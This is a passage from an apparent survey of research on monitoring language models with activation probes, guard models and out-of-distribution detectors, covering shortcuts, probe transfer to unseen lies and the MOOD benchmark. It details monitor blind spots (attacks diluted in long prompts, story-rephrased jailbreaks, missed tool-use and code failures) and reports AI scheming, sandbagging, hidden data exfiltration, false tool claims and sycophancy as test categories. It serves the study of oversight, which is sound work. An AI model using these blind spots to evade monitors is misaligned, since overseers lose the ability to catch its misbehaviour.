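| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

These results match the arithmetic above. Mean and attention pooling dilute the signal from a short request surrounded by harmless code. Taking the maximum detects the request but raises more false alarms, and using windows gives most of the benefit of both. A variant of the maximum probe that sums the peaks of 20 separate scoring directions missed no long attacks but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

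The researchers set a single threshold for each probe using short prompts, so the probes may have missed long attacks while still scoring them above harmless prompts of similar length. The attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, which suggests that it gave lower scores to long inputs in general. A lower threshold for long inputs might have caught some of the missed attacks, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how many.

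Better pooling helped much less with attacks that used new wording. When the attack requests were rewritten as stories, the windowed probe missed 42% and the plain attention probe missed 43%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to look for attacks in the text, missed 21%. These requests were short, so no surrounding text diluted the signal. Better pooling can only recover a signal that w already picks up in some tokens.

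### How many kinds of example a probe needs

If one direction in a model's activations worked for every form of a behaviour, a probe trained on examples of one form would also detect the others. Checkervarty (2026) tested this in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* for three targets: high-stakes situations, replies that could injure a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Most of the test sets for the two reply targets pair a good and a bad reply to the same request, so a probe that only recognised the topic would do no better than guessing.

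Each target had several kinds of conversation. Instruction following had six, each with a different fault, such as an unjustified refusal, an answer that contradicts a document the user supplied, or embellishment. Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others.

| Target | AUROC on other kinds, generated text | AUROC on other kinds, text from existing datasets |
|---|---|---|
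| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Whatever the target, a probe typically got half of its possible improvement on any one kind from 7 to 11 generated examples of that kind. For high-stakes situations, a mixed set worked about as well as examples of the right kind. For instruction following, the probe needed about five times as many examples when they were mixed, close to the factor of six expected if examples of one kind did not help with the other five.

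The good results for high-stakes probes are therefore less impressive, because that target transfers most easily. A chatbot that falsely confirms an item on a to-do list is closer to the instruction-following faults, for which probes scored 0.59 on text from existing datasets, not far above guessing. With training data of all the right kinds, probes for all three targets could reach about 0.98. So the activations contain the information, but training a probe on one fault often doesn't teach it to detect another.

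### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates good from bad in the training data and stops doing so elsewhere. The smallest example needs two activations, one that registers the behaviour and one that registers style. The training data holds two outputs:

(1, 3), a bad output, with label +1

(−1, −3), a harmless output, with label −1

The style number might represent bluntness, if every bad example were blunt and every harmless one polite. Without the constant b, weights (w₁, w₂) that reproduce both labels only have to satisfy w₁ + 3w₂ = 1, because both outputs give this same equation. It has infinitely many solutions. One of them, (1, 0), uses only the behaviour and would work on any style.

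Standard training instead chooses the solution with the smallest w₁² + w₂², which is (0.1, 0.3). A penalty on large weights favours this solution, and gradient descent on the squared error reaches it when started from zero. The solution relies mostly on style because style varies more than behaviour, so the same weight on it changes the score more. Style accounts for 1.8 of the gap of 2 between the two training scores, and behaviour accounts for 0.2.

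A polite bad output, (1, −3), scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, well on the harmless side, although the behaviour is as strong as before. A blunt but harmless output, (−1, 3), scores +0.8. The AUROC on a test set of such pairs would be 0, even though the probe was perfect on its training data and would be perfect on any held-out data from the same source.

If the new outputs have a neutral style instead, bad ones score 0.1 and harmless ones −0.1. The AUROC is 1, but a threshold previously set at 0.5 would miss every bad output. The same shortcut can therefore reverse the ranking or only shrink the scores, and recall at that threshold is zero in both cases.

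One more training example fixes the rule. Adding (1, −3) with label +1 gives a second equation, w₁ − 3w₂ = 1, and the only solution to both equations is (1, 0). Adding a thousand more blunt bad examples would not have changed the rule. This illustrates why varied training data helps, although real activations have thousands of entries and nobody knows in advance which of them represent style.

### Harmful requests that look harmless to a probe

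In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found what looks like this failure in seven open models. They trained each probe on one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same two sets. But they flagged between 0% and 30.5% of the requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, two well-known collections of harmful requests.

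The researchers ran three further tests to find the cause. In the first, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests. In the second, GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench so that they no longer sounded like the originals, and the probes flagged at most 17% of them. In the third, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data, usually scoring above 95%, so the training task required no more than recognizing words and phrases.

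Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes learned phrasing and trigger words instead of harmfulness. The evidence for this is strong for these probes, but it doesn't show that the activations lack a usable signal for harm. Each probe's training data consisted of one harmful collection and one harmless one, and none of the harmless examples were phrased like a harmful request. Phrasing therefore separated the two classes perfectly in training, as the style number did in the worked example.

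The study also concerns users' prompts, whereas a probe on a chatbot's answer can use the difference between refusing a harmful request and giving instructions. HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy on it is recall at the probe's default threshold, and a low score may reflect poor ranking, a misplaced threshold, or both.

Results on Dolly, a collection of harmless instructions, help distinguish poor ranking from a badly placed threshold. One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. Every HarmBench request therefore scored below the top tenth of Dolly, and catching any of them would mean flagging more than 10% of Dolly. A different threshold would not make that probe practical, although its AUROC could in principle still be close to 0.9. Another probe, on Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 14% of Dolly and 41.7% of AdvBench. It kept some ability to rank harmful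 requests above harmless ones, so part of its failure may come from the threshold.

### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Testing a probe on held-out examples from its own training sources can't reveal a shortcut that all those sources share. Leave-one-dataset-out testing is stricter. Evaluators collect K datasets, train the probe on all but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until they have tested on every dataset.

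*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares ordinary cross-validation with leaving whole datasets out of training. It uses 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, attempts to get round a model's safety training, instructions hidden in documents to hijack an agent, and ordinary messages. On Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. Across four models, the drop in AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

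Detection rates varied widely around the average. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, though it was trained on neither. It caught 99% of InjecAgent, a set of hijacking attempts against agents, while the corresponding probe on a small Qwen model caught none. Cross-validation results were above 0.99 for every model, so an operator could hardly have predicted these differences from them.

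Fomin's probes outperformed those that Wang and colleagues trained on the same Llama model, by a wide margin on AdvBench (91% against 15% and 42%) and a smaller one on HarmBench (43% against 7.5% and 29%). The most obvious difference between the studies is the number of training sources, but they also used different classifiers and amounts of data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

Shortcuts are a plausible cause of the drop. Eleven of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could infer the label by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Fomin trained a classifier that identified a prompt's source dataset from its activations with 89% accuracy. Fomin also broke the activations down into a large set of more interpretable features and measured how much each feature's weight changed when a dataset was left out. Of the 50 most influential features,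 14 lost at least half their weight or changed sign.

Yet removing those 14 features barely changed the AUROC, apparently because other features replaced them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the drop. Deleting the directions that best identify the source made the results slightly worse, which suggests that these directions also carry some information about harm. The study tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the training data and training the classifier to ignore the source, but none closed the gap.

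The headline figure of 0.912 may understate how well the probes rank prompts within each dataset. It pools the scores from all the left-out datasets into a single ranking, but a different probe scored each dataset. If one probe gives higher scores overall than another, harmless prompts from its dataset can outrank harmful prompts from the other, even when both probes rank their own datasets well.

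### Asking the model to classify first

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, kept the leave-one-dataset-out design but changed where the probe reads the model's activations. They appended a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to begin its reply by naming the input's class, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of the instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so the user gets the same reply as before. They ranked the harmful prompts from each unseen dataset against one common pool of harmless prompts, so the results do not depend on a threshold.

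An instruction to choose between "malicious" and "benign" raised the AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 3.2 on a Gemma model and 0.6 on a Qwen model whose probe already scored close to the maximum. It helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. An instruction to choose between the meaningless classes "A" and "B" did about as well on Llama and Gemma, while an irrelevant sentence about the ocean made no difference on Llama. The improvement in ranking seems to come from the request to classify, perhaps because it gathers information about the whole prompt in one place. Naming the real classes added some recall at a 1% false positive rate.

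The gains were largest where the probe had been weakest. On Llama, the AUROC for HarmBench rose from 0.81 to 0.91. Fomin's earlier probe on the same model caught only 43% of HarmBench at its default threshold. The two setups differ in their training data, but an AUROC of 0.81 suggests that many of those misses came from the threshold and that the ranking was better than the recall implied.

David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects true harmfulness, and the suffix, a request for a classification, is itself a fixed pattern of the kind that Wang and colleagues distrust. The method has so far been tested only on prompts. The probe's weights stay frozen in use, but a probe trained without the suffix can't simply be used with it, because the activations at the new position are different.

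### Unseen kinds of lying

Evidence about what models write comes mostly from studies of deception, where the source of the training text matters as well as its subject. Text is on-policy if the monitored model wrote it and off-policy if it came from elsewhere, such as a false sentence that researchers paste in as the model's answer. Off-policy lies are easy to make in bulk, but the activations may reflect reading a falsehood more than telling one. Researchers at Anthropic mention this mismatch on the company's alignment blog as one hypothesis for why lie detectors do so badly on new kinds of lies.

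In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes off-policy and tested them on a model's own answers. In each training pair, Gemma 2 9B received the same factual statement once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true. They wanted it to detect the intention to deceive, which might be common to many kinds of lie.

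The mean AUROC across ten test sets was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to convince the user of something false, and 0.374 on a set in which the model was pressured to deny facts it knew. Probes trained on the test sets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the difficulty is in transferring a probe to data it wasn't trained on.

The wording of the instruction pair accounted for 71% of the variation between 2,000 probes, far more than the layer or the choice of facts. Natarajan and colleagues therefore wrote pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration or lying under pressure. They used a few examples from three of the test sets to help pick the best single probe, which averaged 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each test set gave 0.797. This is an upper bound, because they chose each probe after seeing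 its test score, and an operator who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect can't choose that way.

Some probes transfer so badly that they tend to score lies as less deceptive than honest responses. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a mixture of lies and tested them on four other kinds told by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe at two depths in the model and, for comparison, of a probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on.

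| Kind of lie | At 20% of depth | At 66% of depth | Trained on this kind, 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, told on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

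The comparison probes had an advantage beyond their training data. They read the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive, while the other probes read the activations from the answer itself.

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe scores a lie above an honest answer only 13% of the time. Its scores separate the two groups quite well but in the wrong direction, as in the worked example when the style is reversed, possibly because these lies look like polite refusals while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of 0.87, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new lie to know that, and the same reversal would make the probe unreliable for lies told on instruction. Choosing a deeper layer doesn't solve the problem either, since it improved detection for two kinds of lie and worsened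 it for the others.

### Is there one direction for truth?

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that these failures are not enough to show that a model lacks a general direction for truth. On Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) transferred well to the other four. They failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its own answer to agree with the user, and on a set where the user had asked for falsehoods. But a single probe trained on all of these sets together did well on each.

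So one direction works for all these kinds, but training on a few of them doesn't find it. In the earlier equation, u exists, but w is a different direction. Ying and colleagues propose that models contain a range of truth directions, some general and some specific to one subject, and that a probe learns a mixture of them. Joint training shows that the general direction covers the kinds used in training, but not that it would cover a new one.

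They could also account for which transfers succeed. Take two probe directions, w_A from the training subject and w_B from the test subject, and let Σ be the matrix of variances and covariances of the test activations. Their measure of similarity is

w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A × w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted the AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary angle between the directions. The close fit is partly expected, because a probe whose scores agree with those of a nearly perfect probe must rank the outputs nearly as well. Calculating the correlation also requires labelled examples of the test subject to compute w_B, so it can be used to explain a failure afterwards but not to predict one on a behaviour that nobody has labelled.

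Probes trained on ordinary truths did worse on sycophantic lies after the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In the 70B model, their score fell from 0.74 to 0.62. *Did you lie?* (2026) compares lies that a prompt asks for with lies that researchers have trained into a model, and activation-based detectors did much worse on the trained-in lies.

If w fails because it mixes useful directions with misleading ones, removing the misleading ones should help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests this idea on Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers kept only a few of the main directions along which the training activations vary, the probes transferred to three unseen deception datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. In the worked example, this amounts to deleting the style number, which leaves the correct rule.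 It is hard to know which directions to keep before seeing the new data. The researchers had some success using a language model to read the texts at either end of each direction and judge whether that direction would transfer.

More flexible probes have not done better than linear ones on unseen data, and they can fit shortcuts that a linear probe can't express. Oldfield and colleagues added terms that multiply activations together and gained up to 10% in accuracy over linear probes on some categories of harmful prompt, but their training and test data came from the same source. When Moustafa and colleagues tested the same type of probe on unseen lies, it averaged 0.42, compared with 0.47 for the linear probe. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests on Llama, a small neural network scored 0.841 and the linear probe scored 0.912.

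The method of fitting may matter more. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared fitted boundaries with a cruder rule that uses the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. The fitted boundaries did better on familiar benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.954 against 0.911 when each method combined all layers. On the hardest unseen benchmarks, the cruder rule separated harmful from harmless prompts more reliably. However, it still picks up a shortcut that matches the labels exactly. In the worked example, its direction is also (1, 3).

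### Transfer to what?

A good transfer result can also be misleading. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.0 for a probe transferred between lies about different subjects, such as geography and science, in a small Qwen model. However, all the lies followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. Testing on a new subject can't rule this out unless the template changes too.

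Detectors that work from the text of the answers can have the same problem. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The detector had learned to recognize which model wrote the text, so its recall was 89% when the honest and deceptive answers came from different models but 2% when they came from the same one.

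A direction that transfers between very different tasks may still represent something other than its label. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tests whether probes for correct answers track whether the answer is correct or whether the model judges it correct. The two usually agree, so Lu collected cases where they differ: correct answers that the model rejected when asked about them, and wrong answers that it endorsed. Four models of up to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about films.

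A direction fitted to correct and incorrect answers in one subject tended to give higher scores in the other subject to wrong answers the model endorsed than to correct answers it rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons, even though the fitting used no information about the model's opinions. When Lu fitted separate directions for truth and for the model's opinion, only the opinion direction transferred, and it did so every time. The tests used only cases where the model had a firm view, so they don't show how often the model's opinion conflicts with the truth in ordinary use.

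This could be an advantage for a monitor that looks for lies, since a lie is a statement the model itself rejects. A probe for the model's own opinion might catch the false confirmation if the chatbot's activations represent that the call to the to-do list failed. But if the chatbot overlooked the error message and believes the task is on the list, the probe would score the answer as true.

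## Detecting that an output is unlike the training data

Probes and guard models learn from labelled examples, so they often miss kinds of harm that the labels don't cover. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector needs no examples of harm. Developers fit it to a collection of ordinary outputs, called the reference data, and it gives higher scores to new outputs that resemble this data less. It may therefore catch a failure that nobody anticipated, if the output looks unusual.

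### Unfamiliar or unsafe

The accurate answer in Swahili was unfamiliar but safe. Unsafe outputs can also resemble the training data. In one example from MOOD, the benchmark by Feng and colleagues, a chatbot completes a car-maintenance app with code that pastes text from the web address straight into a database command, which lets an attacker delete every record. A detector fitted to plenty of ordinary code would probably give this answer a low unfamiliarity score.

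The choice of reference data affects which outputs score as unusual. If the data includes known insults, a new insult looks familiar. Feng and colleagues used only safe conversations, so known kinds of harm could also score as unusual.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted a text of T tokens:

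perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. If every token had a probability of ½, the perplexity would be 2. Feng and colleagues trained a language model to predict safe conversations, including the user's side, and treated high perplexity as a sign of novelty.

Averaging over tokens hides short anomalies, as mean pooling does in a probe. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, of which 195 have a probability of ½ and five have a probability of 0.001. Its perplexity is 2.3, barely above the 2 it would have if every token had a probability of ½. If 100 tokens had a probability of 0.1 and the rest ½, it would be 4.5. Feng and colleagues saw a similar difference when they looked at individual tokens. Flattery made many tokens improbable, while a chatbot's misuse of an outside program made only a few improbable. A false confirmation is even harder to detect,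 because "the task is on the list" normally follows a call to a to-do program.

Even a perfect model of the familiar data is not always the best detector. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with familiar data from a bell curve centred on 0 and new data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The perfect model ranks −3 as stranger than 2 because −3 is further from 0, although a point at −3 almost certainly comes from the familiar data. Its AUROC works out to 0.86. Ranking the points from left to right would give 0.92, but choosing that ranking requires knowing which side the new data is on.

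### Disagreement between monitors

An ensemble is a group of monitors trained separately for the same task. Their scores should be similar for outputs like the training data but may differ for unfamiliar ones. Feng and colleagues trained five guard models and used the highest score, so that a single high score could raise an alarm.

The ensemble did slightly worse than one guard model because the five scores were highly correlated. Models trained on the same examples tend to learn the same mistaken rule and so give the same wrong answer. If all five have learned that calls to outside programs are harmless, a harmful call will produce no disagreement to detect.

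Disagreement also measures uncertainty about the label, which is different from novelty. Li and colleagues point out that this uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, so if it measured novelty, a large enough training set would leave nothing unfamiliar. In their experiment on images, detection based on a statistical estimate of this uncertainty got worse with more training data. A single model's uncertainty is no more reliable. When they tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, an uncertainty threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 90% of examples from two other datasets.

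### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an output's activations lie from the average of the reference data, taking into account how much the reference data varies in each direction:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the mean of the reference activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the directions are uncorrelated, the formula divides the difference from the mean in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction, then combines the results as in ordinary Euclidean distance.

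For example, two activations might have a mean of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 away from the mean in ordinary distance. The first has a Mahalanobis distance of 2/2 = 1, so it is quite typical. The second has a distance of 2/0.5 = 4, because the reference data rarely lies that far from the mean in that direction.

The correction can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared both distances on 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. The AUROC was 0.733 with ordinary distance and 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance.

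Real activations have thousands of directions, which causes a problem similar to averaging over tokens. Suppose there are 3,600 independent directions and the reference data follows a bell curve in each. With distance measured in standard deviations, each direction adds about 1 to the squared distance, so a typical output lies about 60 standard deviations from the mean. The total varies so much by chance that an output that is ordinary in every other direction must be about 14 standard deviations out in one direction to reach the top 1% of distances. Chance variation in the other directions hides a real but modest difference in a few.

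In tests on images, Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best distinguished one new dataset from the training data, which raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But directions chosen for one new dataset could make detection worse on others, and an operator who doesn't know what failure to expect can't choose them in advance.

The activations may also lack the necessary information. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, close to guessing. Training did not require the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so both produced similar activations.

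One response is to monitor more of the network. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes applying the Mahalanobis distance to the change in activations from each layer to the next, then combining the results. The idea is that an attack causes an abrupt jump somewhere in the network, and the developer doesn't need to know which layer it occurs in.

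### How MOOD keeps failures unfamiliar

MOOD stands for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. Existing guard models have trained on so many known failures that failures new to them are hard to find. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from a public collection. One language model wrote answers with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another scored the answers for harm to produce the labels "safe" and "unsafe".

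They kept seven kinds of failure out of the training set and used them for testing. Four involve unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for instance with a cipher
- false claims about tools, including the false confirmation about the to-do list
- hidden tool use, as when a user asks whether 17 is prime and the chatbot secretly emails the user's data to someone else
- insecure code

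The other three sets contain unusual answers to ordinary prompts. In the scheming set, the chatbot reasons about a hidden harmful goal and how to avoid detection. The sycophancy set contains extreme flattery, and the controlling set contains advice that subtly steers users towards harming themselves.

To check that the failures were new, Feng and colleagues gave another language model a description of each one and had it look for matches in samples of the data. It found the relevant failure in 93% to 100% of each test set, and usually in less than 1% of the training data. The main exception was controlling advice, which it found in 7.8% of the guard models' training conversations. The researchers attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judging model. But the guard models caught controlling advice more often than any other unfamiliar failure, so it may be less new than the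 others. Training and test conversations overlapped in length and reading difficulty, so neither property identifies the failures.

### Combining two scores

The guard model and the OOD detector produce scores on different scales. Feng and colleagues add them with a weight λ:

combined score = guard score + λ × OOD score

The detector's weight, λ, is set to the largest value that doesn't reduce recall on familiar failures at a 1% false positive rate. Choosing it requires no unfamiliar data. When the detector uses both perplexity and Mahalanobis distance, the two scores are put on a common scale and averaged.

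In a weighted sum, a low guard score can cancel the evidence of novelty from a high Mahalanobis distance, so one high score doesn't always raise an alarm. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the threshold is 2. A conversation with a distance of 80 and a guard score of −5 totals 3 and raises an alarm. Another with the same distance but a guard score of −8 totals 0 and passes. This can happen when the guard model has wrongly learned that a kind of conversation is very safe.

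The table gives recall, in percent, for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, when they wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| False claims about tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
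| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
| Controlling advice | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

On the seven test sets of unfamiliar failures, the guard model catches an average of 31.3%, about a third of its recall on familiar failures. Adding both detectors raises the average by about eight points, mostly by catching more jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both detectors, because they count the familiar failures as an eighth test set.

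The gain depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At 0.5% false positives, adding both detectors raises the average across the eight sets only from 33.7% to 35.5%. At 2%, adding both raises it from 44.1% to 50.2%, while adding the Mahalanobis detector alone raises it to 56.3%. These differences are rather uncertain because the calibration set has 2,160 safe conversations, so the 0.5% limit depends on the 11 highest-scoring ones.

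Feng and colleagues also had instruction-tuned models rate how well each conversation complied with written rules and how certain they were of that rating. The compliance ratings alone caught nothing for five of the six base models. The models sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, which pushed the threshold too low to catch the failures. On Gemma 2 9B, adding the certainty rating to the guard model raised its average on the seven unfamiliar failures from 31.3% to 34.0%.

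### Why the tool and code failures escape

Neither detector works well on false claims about tools, hidden tool use or insecure code, and no method in the study reached 20% on any of them. Perplexity probably fails because it is averaged over all the tokens in an output, and only a few tokens in these outputs are unusual.

To study the Mahalanobis distance, Feng and colleagues examined the main directions of variation in the activations of a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Training had taught the model to separate the two, and its activations had largely stopped reflecting distinctions that didn't help with this. Sycophantic and controlling answers fell near the same line, so their activations looked familiar although their content was new. Similarly, dogs can look familiar to an image classifier that never learned to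 tell them from cats.

The tool and code conversations lay further from the line, and Feng and colleagues say the Mahalanobis detector helps most with such clearly unfamiliar sets. That is true only of relative gains. On the same Qwen model, recall on insecure code rose from 0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative improvement, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32% to 54%. Many of the code conversations evidently stayed below the threshold despite their visible distance from the line. This may be partly because confident guard scores cancelled out the Mahalanobis distance, but the published results don't include that distance on its own, so we can't tell from them.

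Training a guard model can make its activations more useful for detecting unfamiliar outputs. With the Mahalanobis distance, average recall on the unfamiliar failures was 38.1% using the trained guard model's activations and 32.1% using the original Gemma model's. Ganguly and colleagues cite earlier work that found the opposite, with fine-tuning breaking up the clusters that make unfamiliar texts stand out, so developers probably need to test activations from both the original and trained models.

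### Larger models and more varied training

Larger guard models generally caught more unfamiliar failures. The table gives average recall in percent on the seven unfamiliar sets at 1% false positives.

| Base model | Guard model | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5 | 37.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4 | 27.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3 | 39.2 |
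| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9 | 33.3 |

The smallest Qwen model with both detectors slightly outperformed a guard model 20 times its size, and Feng and colleagues cite this comparison when they recommend OOD detection. In the Gemma results, however, the 2B model with detectors did worse than the 9B guard model alone, and at 27B the detectors added almost nothing. The researchers suspect that their training settings, which were the same for every size, didn't suit the largest Gemma model.

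Novelty detection might be unnecessary if guard models trained on enough kinds of failure begin to detect new ones. This is hard to test because the seven failures are related. For example, adding hidden tool use to the training data raised the Gemma 2 9B model's recall on false claims about tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, which shows that the two failures are similar but is little evidence that variety itself helps.

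Feng and colleagues therefore used a better comparison to test whether variety itself helps. They trained seven guard models, each with one of the failures added to its training data. For each test set, they counted the conversations flagged by at least one of the six models trained on other failures. They then trained a single model on those six failures together. If variety helps, the single model should catch more conversations than the six separate models combined.

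On Gemma 2 9B, the single model caught clearly more scheming (82% against 58%) and hidden tool use (41% against 24%) than the six separate models. It caught fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%) and about as many cases of sycophancy, and detection of insecure code stayed below 2%. The researchers conclude that variety in the training data helps with some failures, but not reliably. The comparison slightly disadvantages the single model, because each of the six separate models was allowed its own 1% false-positive rate, so together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, against 1% for the single model.

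### Harmless novelty

On MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations, the guard model alone flagged none, the guard model combined with perplexity flagged 10.9%, and the guard model combined with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. A company that used the Mahalanobis version and expanded into East Africa would flag nearly every new user who wrote in Swahili.

Feng and colleagues' remedy, adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data, cut the share to 7.6% without changing average recall on failures.

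So few examples can have such an effect because each one adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its distance from the mean. Suppose 40,000 reference outputs have a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and Swahili outputs lie 10 units from the mean in that direction. They are then 10/√0.01 = 100 standard deviations away. Adding 20 Swahili outputs to the reference set hardly moves the mean, but it raises the variance by about 20 × 10²/40,000 = 0.05, to 0.06. The distance falls to 10/√0.06, or about 41 standard deviations, so the detector now treats large differences in that direction as less unusual.

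The same change lowers the score of any other output that differs in that direction, including a harmful answer in Swahili. MOOD has no set of harmful Swahili conversations, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the repair creates a blind spot for them.

Computing a new mean and covariance updates the monitor without retraining the guard model, whose weights stay frozen. The computation takes no gradient descent, but the mean and covariance are still fitted to data, and changing them alters the scores of outputs that have nothing to do with Swahili.

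### A detector fitted only to safe text

Ganguly and colleagues report much better results for T3, a detector they fitted to about 40,000 safe English prompts. It represents each text with three existing embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers, and measures where the text lies relative to its nearest neighbours. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive texts in OffensEval, a collection of social media posts, T3 flagged 2% of harmless texts, compared with 52% for the next best system tested. T3 also had an AUROC of about 0.95 to 0.98 on toxic texts in 14 languages, although its reference data was in English.

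This seems to contradict the Swahili result, but the two studies tested different things. Ganguly and colleagues describe a protocol in which the harmless test texts came from the same sources as T3's reference data, so the German test compared toxic German with harmless English. A detector that flagged all German text would do well on this test but be useless for German users. The AUROC above 0.99 on harmful programming requests has the same weakness, because those requests were compared with general prompts rather than with harmless programming requests. Swahili conversations like those in MOOD would be a fairer test of the claim that T3 transfers across languages.

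The results are also weaker for harmful prompts that look more ordinary. On XSTest, the better of two versions of T3 had an AUROC of 0.68, and it flagged 81% of harmless texts at the threshold that caught 95% of the harmful ones.

T3 is not entirely inductive either, because two of its four measurements depend on the other texts in the test batch. These two count the safe reference texts within a neighbourhood around the new text that is just large enough to contain its nearest neighbours in the batch. If many similar texts arrive together, this neighbourhood shrinks and contains fewer safe texts, so the same text can look stranger in one batch than in another. The other two measurements avoid this by checking whether the new text falls within the neighbourhoods of safe reference texts.

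### Ordinary answers for unusual reasons

An output may look normal even though the model produced it in an abnormal way. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center proposed looking for such cases. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a hypothetical model that predicts what cameras in a vault will see. The model may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will stay in place, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The picture is the same in both cases, but the model's internal process should differ. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag that difference without requiring anyone to understand the process.

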